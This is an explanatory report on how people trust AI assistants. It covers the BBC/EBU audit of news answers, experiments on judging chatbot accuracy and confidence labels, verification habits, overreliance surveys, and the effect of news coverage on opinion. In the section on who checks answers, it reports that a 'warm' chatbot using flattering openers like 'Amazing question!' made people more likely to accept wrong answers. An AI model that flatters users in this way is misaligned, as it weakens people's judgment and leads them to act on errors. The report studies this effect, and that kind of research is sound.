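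### How well AI assistants answer questions about the news

In late May and early June 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a test of AI assistants. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They asked the assistants to use each broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster. The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reported the following results.

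| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The headline figure of 45% counts answers with a significant problem of any kind, including sourcing problems such as a missing link or a link to the wrong page. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and the rate for each of the four assistants was between 18% and 22%. Gemini's poor sourcing raised the overall figure considerably. Without Gemini, it was about 34%. Yet BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), the companion study of public opinion, describes the 45% as answers with a "significant error". Someone who learned of the test from that description could easily distrust AI answers more than the results justify.

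Reliability also varied widely between questions. Of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 9% had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake. People should therefore be much more wary of answers about fast-changing stories. In late May 2025, several assistants still named Francis as pope, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

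When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a comedy segment as if it were news and linked to an unrelated video from The Telegraph. A year earlier, Google had limited satire in AI Overviews, a separate product.

The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because AI assistants compete with them for audiences. The assistants were also told to rely on a particular broadcaster, which few ordinary users ask for and which may have made sourcing harder. But the published examples include the answers and links, so outsiders can judge some of the problems themselves.

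The assistants may have improved. In the BBC's own tests, 51% of 362 answers had a significant problem in December 2024, compared with 37% of 237 answers in the 2025 round. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller drop in answers with accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be. The comparison is rough because the BBC also switched from paid to free versions of some assistants and made small changes to its method.

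These results describe models that have since been replaced, so the 20% figure may not reflect how often today's assistants get the news wrong. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes newer tests in which chatbots could get the facts right and still fail on context and judgement.

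### What people say they would do after an error

The BBC and Ipsos surveyed 2,000 British adults in May 2025. Just over a third said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did half of those under 35. In their foreword, the EBU and BBC say these respondents "completely" trust it, which is stronger than the audience study's wording. One participant in the accompanying discussion groups said that people expect humans to make mistakes but expect AI to "give out the right answer no matter what".

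Most respondents expected errors to have a major impact on their trust in an AI summary. The table shows how many said so for each kind of error.

| Kind of error | Expected a major impact |
|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 84% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 81% |
| Wrong source or attribution | 76% |
| Opinion added by the AI | 73% |

The same survey included an experiment with a much smaller effect. Everyone saw a real AI news summary that contained an error, but only half of the participants also read that journalists had checked it and found errors. After people learned about the errors, the share who instinctively disagreed with the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" rose by 11 percentage points. ("Instinctively" refers to Ipsos's technique of timing how quickly people respond.)

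The two results measure slightly different things, since a person could stop trusting the faulty summary and still trust AI summaries in general, which would be sensible after one error. Even so, the contrast is a good reason to doubt survey answers about how strongly people would react. Participants in the experiment learned of the error from journalists, so their experience was closer to reading a news report about a failure than to witnessing one. But the experiment measured their attitudes immediately, and they learned nothing about how often such errors occur.

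After seeing the summary, 45% said they would be less likely to ask AI about the news in future. BBC and Ipsos did not follow up to check whether they actually asked it less. Their answers about checking for errors suggest that many wouldn't. While 64% instinctively agreed that it was important to watch for errors in AI content, only 38% instinctively said they would question an AI summary. A man in one of the discussion groups said that "most of us skim and don't notice small errors".

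In the wider population, weekly use of AI for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide between 2025 and 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) reports on a survey by the British media regulator Ofcom. The rise doesn't show that the 45% failed to do what they said they would, because most of the public never took part in the experiment and many may never have heard about the errors.

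In a Reuters Institute survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Good experiences may have raised users' trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more willing to try them. Non-users' opinions must come largely from other people and the media, so publicized failures could influence them more. The institute didn't ask non-users where their opinions came from.

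### Apple's news alerts and blame for the named source

An AI error can also damage trust in a news organization that had no part in it. In 2024, Apple began using AI to summarize groups of iPhone notifications. That December, a summary under the BBC's name falsely said that the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive had shot himself. The BBC, which had not reported this, complained to Apple. More false alerts followed, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps.

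Someone who asks ChatGPT about the news knows that ChatGPT wrote the answer, but a person glancing at a locked phone could easily have mistaken Apple's summary for a BBC headline. A reader who therefore blamed the BBC for Apple's error would have had reason to trust the BBC less.

BBC and Ipsos found that people mostly blame the AI when they know it wrote the summary. When asked who was at fault for an error, 20% assigned a high level of fault to the technology, 18% to the company behind it and 13% to the news provider. But when asked a broader question, 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news. In the discussion groups, people tended to blame the AI for a wrong date, which seems inexcusable in a machine because a person could easily avoid it. They put more of the blame on the named source when an error changed the meaning of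 a story.

This differs from the experiment in which a technician with AI support took most of the blame for a failure. The technician had used the AI, whereas news organizations often have no say in how an assistant summarizes their work. Blaming them is harder to justify, unless the original article was wrong or the outlet supplied the summary itself. Outlets increasingly supply AI summaries. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 20% of people in nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week.

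Errors in AI summaries could do a lot of damage to news brands if people react as they say they would. According to the EBU and BBC, 42% of British adults say they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. But this is another prediction about their own behaviour, and the published results of the BBC and Ipsos experiment don't show how much learning about the errors changed trust in the outlets named.

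Overall trust in news fell to 37% in 2026, the lowest since 2015, according to Reuters Institute figures quoted by Advanced Television. Too many other things affect trust in news to attribute the fall to AI. A better test would be to show people the same faulty summary with and without a news brand's name, ask how much they trust that brand, and record whether they still choose its stories a few weeks later.

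## Experiments comparing confidence in chatbot answers with their accuracy

People rarely open the sources behind an AI answer, so they mostly have to judge it by how it reads. Someone who has heard that chatbots make things up may still not recognize an invented answer. Researchers can test this by asking people how likely particular answers are to be right and comparing their confidence with whether the answers were correct.

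### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers and colleagues ran such a test with three language models. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, at levels from high school to professional exams. A small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions.

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the possible next pieces of text. For the multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and rescaled them to add up to 100%. If A had the highest probability, at 46%, the model's answer was A and its confidence was 46%. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether the answer it had just given was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

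Each of the 122 participants read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but not these figures, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The rows for matched wording come from a second experiment, described below.

| | GPT-3.5, exam questions | PaLM 2, exam questions | GPT-4o, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected calibration error (points)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
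| People, ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| People, matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| **Discrimination (0.5 = guessing)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people's calibration error was 16 points larger than the model's for GPT-3.5 and 14 points larger for PaLM 2, mainly because people were too confident. For trivia questions, the difference was only about two points, partly because the model's confidence was too low.

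The choice of questions may have exaggerated people's overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues wanted a spread of confidence levels, so they included unusually many questions on which the model was unsure. GPT-4o got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. But people's calibration error was largest for PaLM 2, and the choice of questions can't explain that, because PaLM 2's accuracy was about 50% on both the selected questions and the full test.

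The discrimination scores are more worrying. Given one right answer and one wrong one, people rated the right one higher only about 59% of the time, while the model's own confidence was higher for the right one at least 74% of the time. The model's confidence could have helped people decide which answers to doubt, but they couldn't get that information from the explanations.

Participants also had little knowledge of their own to rely on. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also gave their own final answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two answers differed, the participant was right 33% of the time and the model 39%. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging the model's answers, though real experts might be.

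All three models are now obsolete. If chatbots have become more accurate while people's confidence in their answers has stayed the same, that confidence will be better calibrated even though people's judgment hasn't changed. People may be no better at spotting the remaining errors.

A much larger experiment from June 2025 also found that people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about gardening, physics or medicine. The errors in the wrong answers were watering a snake plant every day, multiplying force by mass to get acceleration, and giving a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. If ratings follow a bell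 curve, this difference corresponds to a discrimination score of about 0.55.

Most of these people probably knew that chatbots make mistakes. In a separate survey by Warren and colleagues a month earlier, 81% of 1,000 American AI users said they had received a false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days. Knowing that errors are common evidently isn't enough for people to recognize one on an unfamiliar subject.

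### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how the model's answer was presented. Each answer began with a statement of confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure), followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Answers with long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while those without an explanation had about nine.

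People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Their average discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to the problem, because developers adjust models towards the answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones.

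The wording of an answer strongly affected people's confidence in it, which was lowest when the answer expressed doubt and highest when it expressed certainty. This wording was initially unrelated to the model's internal confidence, because each question appeared with all three versions for different participants. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap narrowed, as the table shows.

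This was a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot that consistently expressed the right amount of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues also chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" to get good results on the same data. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's calibration error was 20 points and their discrimination 0.65, still better than with ordinary explanations.

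Matched wording did not make people's final answers more accurate. They could see that the chatbot's answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Outside the laboratory, a warning is useful mainly if the user then looks the answer up.

### Labels that indicate confidence or sources

Warren and colleagues tested factuality indicators, design features meant to help people decide whether an answer is true. Some participants saw a plain answer. Others saw it with a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, icons for sources, or icons plus a sentence about how much the sources agreed.

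The type of indicator made little difference to trust. Before participants learned whether the answer was right, they trusted it slightly more with a simple label or source icons than with a percentage, but no indicator produced significantly more trust than the answer alone. Once they knew, the differences between indicators disappeared.

The level of confidence had a clearer effect. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. In the same groups, they also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62. The marked confidence was unrelated to whether an answer was right, but it affected ratings as much as correctness did. Its effect was similar for right and wrong answers, so a confidence indicator would help people a little if it were accurate and mislead them just as much if it were not.

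People also disagree about what a confidence label means. Of the eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work, a belief that gives a user less reason to check the answer.

The experiment measured opinions of a screenshot, so it can't show whether an indicator would stop anyone from acting on a wrong answer. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies that did examine reliance. In one, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. In another, people who checked the sources got better at deciding when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

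### Expecting an AI to be equally good at everything

People who can't judge an individual answer might still learn which subjects an AI is good at. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 people to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI system or another person. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the true scores.

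Without this feedback, people expected the AI to score 3 points higher than they would, and another person to score only 0.8 points higher. Feedback made these estimates more accurate, mostly within the first four to six sets. After 15 rounds of feedback, people still rated the better AI about 0.6 points above an equally good person.

Participants were slower to learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses. They expected an AI that did well in one subject to do well in the others, much more than they did for a person. When a weak AI did worse than they expected in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including video games and mathematics, where they had underrated it. They learned something about the differences between subjects, but their estimates stayed too close to the overall average.

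Human projection concerns which tasks people think are hard for an AI. Kelly and colleagues found that people also expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together. That expectation may be more sensible than it looks, because the "AI system" in their study combined several language models. They chose a model separately for each subject to match the AI's scores with those of real people, and a single model's abilities might have been more alike across subjects. Still, participants who saw the scores had evidence about this particular system and used too little of it.

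### Who checks an answer

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers when checking was easy. They gave 199 people six difficult questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognized themselves in a mirror. A chatbot answered half of the questions wrongly. A button below each answer opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

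Most participants checked ordinary websites either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). They were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They checked more often when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but that judgment was a poor guide because it led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit websites and more likely to accept the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. But Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so some participants may have lost trust because they caught the chatbot in an error, rather than checked because they already distrusted it. Familiarity with AI terms did not predict checking, although people who knew more about AI were more often right when the chatbot was wrong.

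Visiting websites didn't make participants more accurate overall. Yazan and colleagues think many of them stopped as soon as they found one source that agreed with the chatbot. The choice of questions may explain the result just as much, because the researchers picked topics on which online sources conflict and used common misleading search results as the chatbot's wrong answers. Checking websites would probably work better on ordinary questions.

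Half of the participants used a "warm" chatbot, which added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer, after allowing for other factors. Yazan and colleagues emphasize that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they decided whether to trust it.

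The share of people who checked is probably higher than in everyday life. Participants knew the extension was recording them, and many people dropped out when they learned they would have to install it.

### Using AI more than people say they would

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied the earlier decision of whether to ask a chatbot at all. Their three preregistered studies had 2,691 participants and used short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56. One group said whether they would prefer to do each task alone or with AI. A different group did the tasks with the option of using a chatbot.

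| Tasks | Said they would prefer to use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 38% |
| Harder | 46% | 57% |
| All | 33% | 47% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because the first group stated a preference rather than predicting their behaviour. A person might prefer to do sums herself but use a chatbot when it is already on the screen. Still, opinion polls that ask people what they want from AI can understate how much they use it.

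People also expected AI to save them 56 seconds per task, but it saved only about 8 seconds, and that saving could have been due to chance. On the easy tasks, using AI took 10 seconds longer. It did reduce the mental effort people reported, though by less than they had predicted, so using it wasn't necessarily irrational.

In the third study, participants who had to use AI for their first two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% among those who had started by working alone. People can therefore come to use AI more out of habit or convenience, without thinking it is more accurate.

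### Unchecked AI output at work

Several surveys cover how often people use AI output without checking it. The largest is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Resume Now, which sells a résumé builder, surveyed just over 1,000 American workers for its *AI Oversight Gap Report*. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) describes the website Omni Calculator's survey of over 400 engineers and engineering students.

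| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees | Have relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Students | Have relied on AI output without evaluating it | 76% |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Students | Do so at least sometimes | 49% |
| Resume Now | American workers | Review AI output rarely or only occasionally | 35% |
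| Warren and colleagues | American AI users | Never verify answers | 4% |
| Allwork.Space | Engineers and students | Verify output before relying on it | nearly 90% |

The 66% of employees who said they relied on AI output without evaluating it include those who said they did so "rarely." Among students, leaving out that answer reduces the share from 76% to 49%. The often-repeated claim that two-thirds of workers don't check AI output therefore overstates the finding.

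These figures are also self-reported, and people seem to exaggerate how often they check, as they did with the links in AI search summaries.

Even the lower figures could represent a lot of unchecked work, since 28% of the 23,717 American employees Gallup surveyed in February 2026 used AI at least a few times a week. Better AI won't necessarily solve the problem. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which workers who overestimate an AI can cut their own effort so much that a better AI makes their joint results worse.

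### How distrust of AI and overreliance can coexist

In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 54% of people were wary of trusting AI, yet many workers had used its output without evaluating it. These findings seem to conflict only if both measure how accurate people think AI answers are.

People answering a poll about "AI" may consider much more than accuracy. Gillespie and colleagues found that people doubted AI's safety, security and effect on society more than its technical ability. A person can fear for her job or privacy and still expect a chatbot to correctly name the capital of Syria. Participants in Kelly and colleagues' study expected an AI to beat them at trivia by 3 points out of 12, which suggests they didn't think it was usually wrong.

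Someone who doubts AI's accuracy in general may not apply that doubt to particular answers. Suppose she thinks a chatbot is right 80% of the time. Each answer comes with a fluent explanation that seems to support it, so she might feel 90% sure of every one. Her general opinion would then contradict her individual judgments, but she might never notice, because nothing prompts her to add those judgments up. Researchers could test for this by asking people how many of the next 40 answers they expect to be right, and then how sure they are of each one.

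Leaving a doubtful answer unchecked can also be reasonable. Checking is worthwhile, assuming that it reliably catches errors, when

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose that 20% of answers are wrong and a check takes two minutes. If an error would waste five minutes, checking saves one minute on average, so it isn't worth doing. If an error would waste an hour, checking saves 12 minutes on average, so it is. Someone who can't tell which answers are suspicious has the same reason to check every answer of a given kind, so she should check all of them or none. Most of Yazan and colleagues' participants did one or the other. This reasoning does not excuse the lawyers who filed invented citations, because their errors could do harm that far outweighed the time needed for a check.

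### Whether heavy users and distrustful people are different people

Polls and behavior may also seem inconsistent because they reflect different people. Those who tell pollsters that they distrust AI may hardly use it, while those who accept its answers may trust it. Some of the evidence supports this. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, frequent chatbot users trusted chatbots more, and people with more trust checked less. Gillespie and colleagues found more trust and more use in emerging economies than in advanced ones.

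But some people must use AI regularly without trusting it. In the advanced economies, 58% of people used AI regularly and only 39% trusted it, so at least 19% used it regularly without trusting it. In the emerging economies, the figures were 80% and 57%, so at least 23% did. These shares are higher if some people trust AI but don't use it regularly. In Yazan and colleagues' data, the correlation between use and trust was 0.33, so how often people used chatbots accounted for only about 11% of the variation in trust.

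People who use AI without trusting it are not overrelying on it if they check the results. The engineers and students Allwork.Space describes seem to do that, since 86% used AI, only 6% trusted its results without hesitation, and nearly nine in ten said they verified them. A stronger test of overreliance would look for people who distrust AI answers but leave some unchecked.

The survey results from Warren and colleagues imply that at least 9% of respondents gave AI answers a low rating for trustworthiness but didn't always check them. The average rating was 3.14 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 1.08, so at least 11% of respondents must have chosen 1 or 2. Only 14 people in 1,000 said they always verified answers. The survey doesn't show which answers the distrustful respondents left unchecked, and an error in a drug dose can do much more harm than one in a recipe.

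## News coverage of AI failures and opinion over time

Some of the distrust people express in surveys probably comes from the news, since few people see many AI failures themselves. But the news can't give them a representative sample of failures. The public hears about a failure only if someone discovers it, a journalist learns of it and it makes a good story, and some kinds of failure are far more likely than others to meet these conditions.

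### Which failures reach the databases

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass before it appears in a public incident database. The table shows how they apply to two of their examples, a chatbot's shocking reply and a credit-scoring model that penalizes people from certain postcodes. Some details were added for illustration.

| Filter | Chatbot's shocking reply | Unfair credit model |
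|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | The user sees it at once | Each applicant sees only their own refusal |
| Attribution: someone recognizes it as an AI failure | Obvious | Applicants may not know a model was involved |
| Recording: a record survives | A screenshot | Scattered bank files |
| Disclosure: someone reports it | The user posts it and it goes viral | No applicant can afford to pursue it |
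| Capture: the database picks it up | English-language news stories | No news story |
| Scope: it fits the database's definition | A single event | A pattern with no clear date |

Small differences at each filter compound into a large one. Suppose 80% of cases like the chatbot reply get through each filter, compared with 30% of cases like the credit model. About 26% of the chatbot cases would reach the database, but only 0.07% of the credit cases, a 360-fold difference. These percentages are invented to illustrate why no single figure for "the share of AI errors that get reported" can apply to every kind of error. People who learn about AI from the news could easily worry too much about bizarre replies and too little about discrimination that is hard to notice.

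The AI Incident Database also depends on who sends in reports. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, and 123 named people account for 84% of the 5,866 submissions. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025, and warned that sampling bias heavily affects any statistics drawn from it. Incidents had about five reports on average, with a range of one to 58. After the editors began tagging formal responses from the organizations involved, only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

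### What a rising count means

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger catalogue, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to find and classify news reports. In November 2026 it had about 18,935 entries, covering incidents, in which AI contributed to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. One entry that month was about Anthropic's Claude accidentally deleting a law professor's lecture notes. Others were about 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas and Norway's restrictions on new data centres, neither of which involved a malfunction.

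The monitor can also count one event several times, because its software may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate stories. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

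According to the OECD, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention, even though they have fallen as a share of all AI news. A regular reader may therefore see more stories about AI harm each year.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. Some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. A theme's share can shrink even when the number of reports about it grows. If privacy reports rose from 200 out of 1,000 to 300 out of 2,000, their share would fall from 20% to 15%.

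Many of the reported harms are also weak evidence of how reliable AI is. According to TIME, reports of people using AI maliciously, particularly for scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022, more than reports of any other kind of harm. When a scammer uses AI to imitate someone's voice and the victim believes it, the system has done what its user wanted. News of such a scam gives people good reason to be suspicious of phone calls, but not to doubt a chatbot's answers.

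### Caution in North American news

The tone of AI news varies between regions. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 8,924 English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models identified the moral of each story. Morals about risk, scepticism and greed were more common in North America than elsewhere, and morals about progress and cooperation were less common.

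Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles from their search that were not mainly about AI, to test whether North American journalists are unusually worried about AI or write negatively about most subjects.

| Estimated share of negative articles | About AI | Not mainly about AI |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 33% | 41% |
| Other three regions | 13% to 15% | 15% to 25% |

Articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral in North America than elsewhere. North American news was also more negative overall, though its AI articles were less negative than its other articles. After Piper and Pearman adjusted for negative tone, the gap was five points. This adjustment may overcorrect, because warning about AI can itself make an article negative. English-language newspapers may also be a poor guide to what most people in China or the Middle East read.

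### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

Even balanced coverage could lower trust if people gave bad news more weight than good news. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, argued that they do, and that a single mistake can destroy trust that took a long time to build. He called this the asymmetry principle. Bad events, such as accidents or lies, are usually specific and easy to notice, while good performance often means that nothing happened. A nuclear plant that runs safely for another day doesn't make the news. Slovic also thought that people find sources of bad news more credible, and that distrust sustains itself because people avoid the experiences that might change their minds.

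Slovic and his colleagues asked 103 students how much each of 45 invented news events about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. Bad news had much more effect than good news. The most effective piece of good news was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

The students were predicting their own reactions, and the BBC and Ipsos research on AI news summaries suggests that people may overestimate how they would react. Many of the students may also have already distrusted nuclear power and found bad news easier to believe.

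Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news had more effect than good news overall and among people with moderate views, but people with clear views mostly interpreted events in line with what they already thought. A report of an AI failure may therefore reduce trust the most among people who haven't made up their minds, and mainly confirm the opinions of those who already dislike AI.

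Some asymmetry is reasonable. When a system rarely fails, a user learns more about its error rate from one failure than from one success, as in the Beta model of a failure seen at first hand. The asymmetry implies poor calibration only if people react more strongly than the evidence justifies, and ratings of invented news events can't establish that.

### How a small event can have large consequences

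Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why some minor accidents cause a huge public reaction while some serious dangers attract little attention. In their account, journalists, experts, officials, campaigners and people in ordinary conversation pass on information about an event, and each can make the danger seem larger or smaller by choosing what to repeat and how to describe it. People respond to the version that reaches them, and their responses can also affect companies that had nothing to do with the event, for example through lost sales or new laws.

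Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992) tested the theory by comparing 128 hazardous events in the United States by physical harm, press coverage, public perceptions and wider consequences. Perceptions and public responses were more closely related to how many people were exposed to a hazard than to how many were killed or injured. This fits some AI failures well. Google's advice to put glue on pizza apparently hurt nobody, but it came from a product that a huge number of people could use.

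The theory is hard to disprove, because it allows for both exaggerated and muted reactions. It is more useful as a list of things to measure separately. The Cruise crash, for example, had large consequences for the company but no lasting effect on trust as measured in national surveys.

### A Dutch panel during ChatGPT's first year

To test whether coverage changes opinion, researchers need to know what people thought before and after it appeared, and preferably what each of them read. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of information for the Netherlands. The researchers were looking for a moral panic, a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the threat, and expected news coverage and public opinion to become more negative over time.

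Dubèl and colleagues surveyed a panel of Dutch adults five times. The first survey, of 2,216 people, recorded how many days a week each person used various newspapers and news sites. The other four, between January and October 2023, asked whether people had heard of ChatGPT. Those who had then rated how much it would affect society, and whether it would make society worse or better. The table gives the averages after they removed careless and inconsistent respondents.

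| Survey in 2023 | People | Had heard of ChatGPT | Size of effect (1 = none, 7 = large) | Direction of effect (1 = worse, 7 = better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 1,212 | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 1,083 | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 910 | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 750 | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

Dubèl and colleagues also collected 2,056 Dutch news articles that mentioned ChatGPT. Software classified each sentence about it as positive, neutral or negative, and agreed fairly well with a human coder on a sample of 100 sentences. To estimate how much negative coverage each person had seen, they used the articles from the four weeks before each survey. In simplified form, the calculation for each news outlet was

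days read per week × number of articles about ChatGPT × average share of negative sentences

If a newspaper had published ten articles in which an average of 20% of sentences were negative, someone who read it five days a week would get a score of 10 from it. A person's total was the sum of their scores for all outlets.

News exposure did help people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the statistical model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure (one standard deviation above average) would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below). The model adjusted for age, education, social media use and attitudes to technology.

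But people who saw more negative coverage did not become significantly more pessimistic about ChatGPT's effect on society. The estimate is precise enough that one standard deviation more negative coverage is unlikely to have lowered opinion by much more than 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Coverage that described ChatGPT in stronger terms did not make people expect a larger effect either.

Average views of ChatGPT's effect fell from 3.58 to 3.32 between winter and spring. Dubèl and colleagues matched articles to readers, so they could test whether the tone of newspaper coverage caused the fall, which the averages alone could not show. If it had, readers of the more negative outlets should have become more pessimistic than other readers, but the researchers found no sign of this. The average could also have fallen without anyone changing their mind, if the people who first heard of ChatGPT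 that spring were more sceptical than those who already knew about it.

Dubèl and colleagues report that opinion became slightly more positive over time. This finding covers only the recovery after the spring survey, because their model compares each answer with the person's previous one and has no earlier answers to compare with the winter ones. In the news coverage, the share of negative sentences fell during the year and the share of neutral ones rose.

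Between the spring and summer surveys, news broke that lawyers had cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. The average view of ChatGPT's effect on society improved over those months. This is only weak evidence that the story did no harm, because many Dutch readers may never have seen it, and Dubèl and colleagues did not count articles about failures separately. They also did not ask whether people trusted ChatGPT's answers.

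The study doesn't rule out some influence from the news. It estimated exposure from people's usual reading habits, so the specific articles they read are unknown. The estimate did predict who would hear of ChatGPT, but the tone of coverage is harder to measure than the number of articles. The analysis of coverage also left out television and social media, where a screenshot of a failure can reach people who don't read newspapers.

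### Experiments with news about AI

In an experiment, researchers know what participants have read because they control it. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment from March and April 2024 in which 1,491 American adults read short texts about recent advances. Half read about AI and half about other science. After each text, participants rated how much they trusted the advance.

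| Subject | AI text | Other science text | Trust in the AI advance, compared with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 standard deviations lower |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 lower |
| Relationships | Chatbots as romantic partners | Brain chemistry and romantic love | 1.22 lower |

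Nikolova and Angrisani write that learning about AI decreased trust compared with learning about other science. The experiment shows only that people trusted the AI advances less. Nobody rated their trust before reading, so the texts might have raised trust in both groups by different amounts. The paired texts also differ in more than whether they involve AI. For example, one pair compares a chatbot that acts as a romantic partner, which people may find objectionable, with a finding about brain chemistry, which they can only believe or doubt. The medical texts make the fairest comparison, since both describe ways to fight cancer, and they produced the smallest gap in trust.

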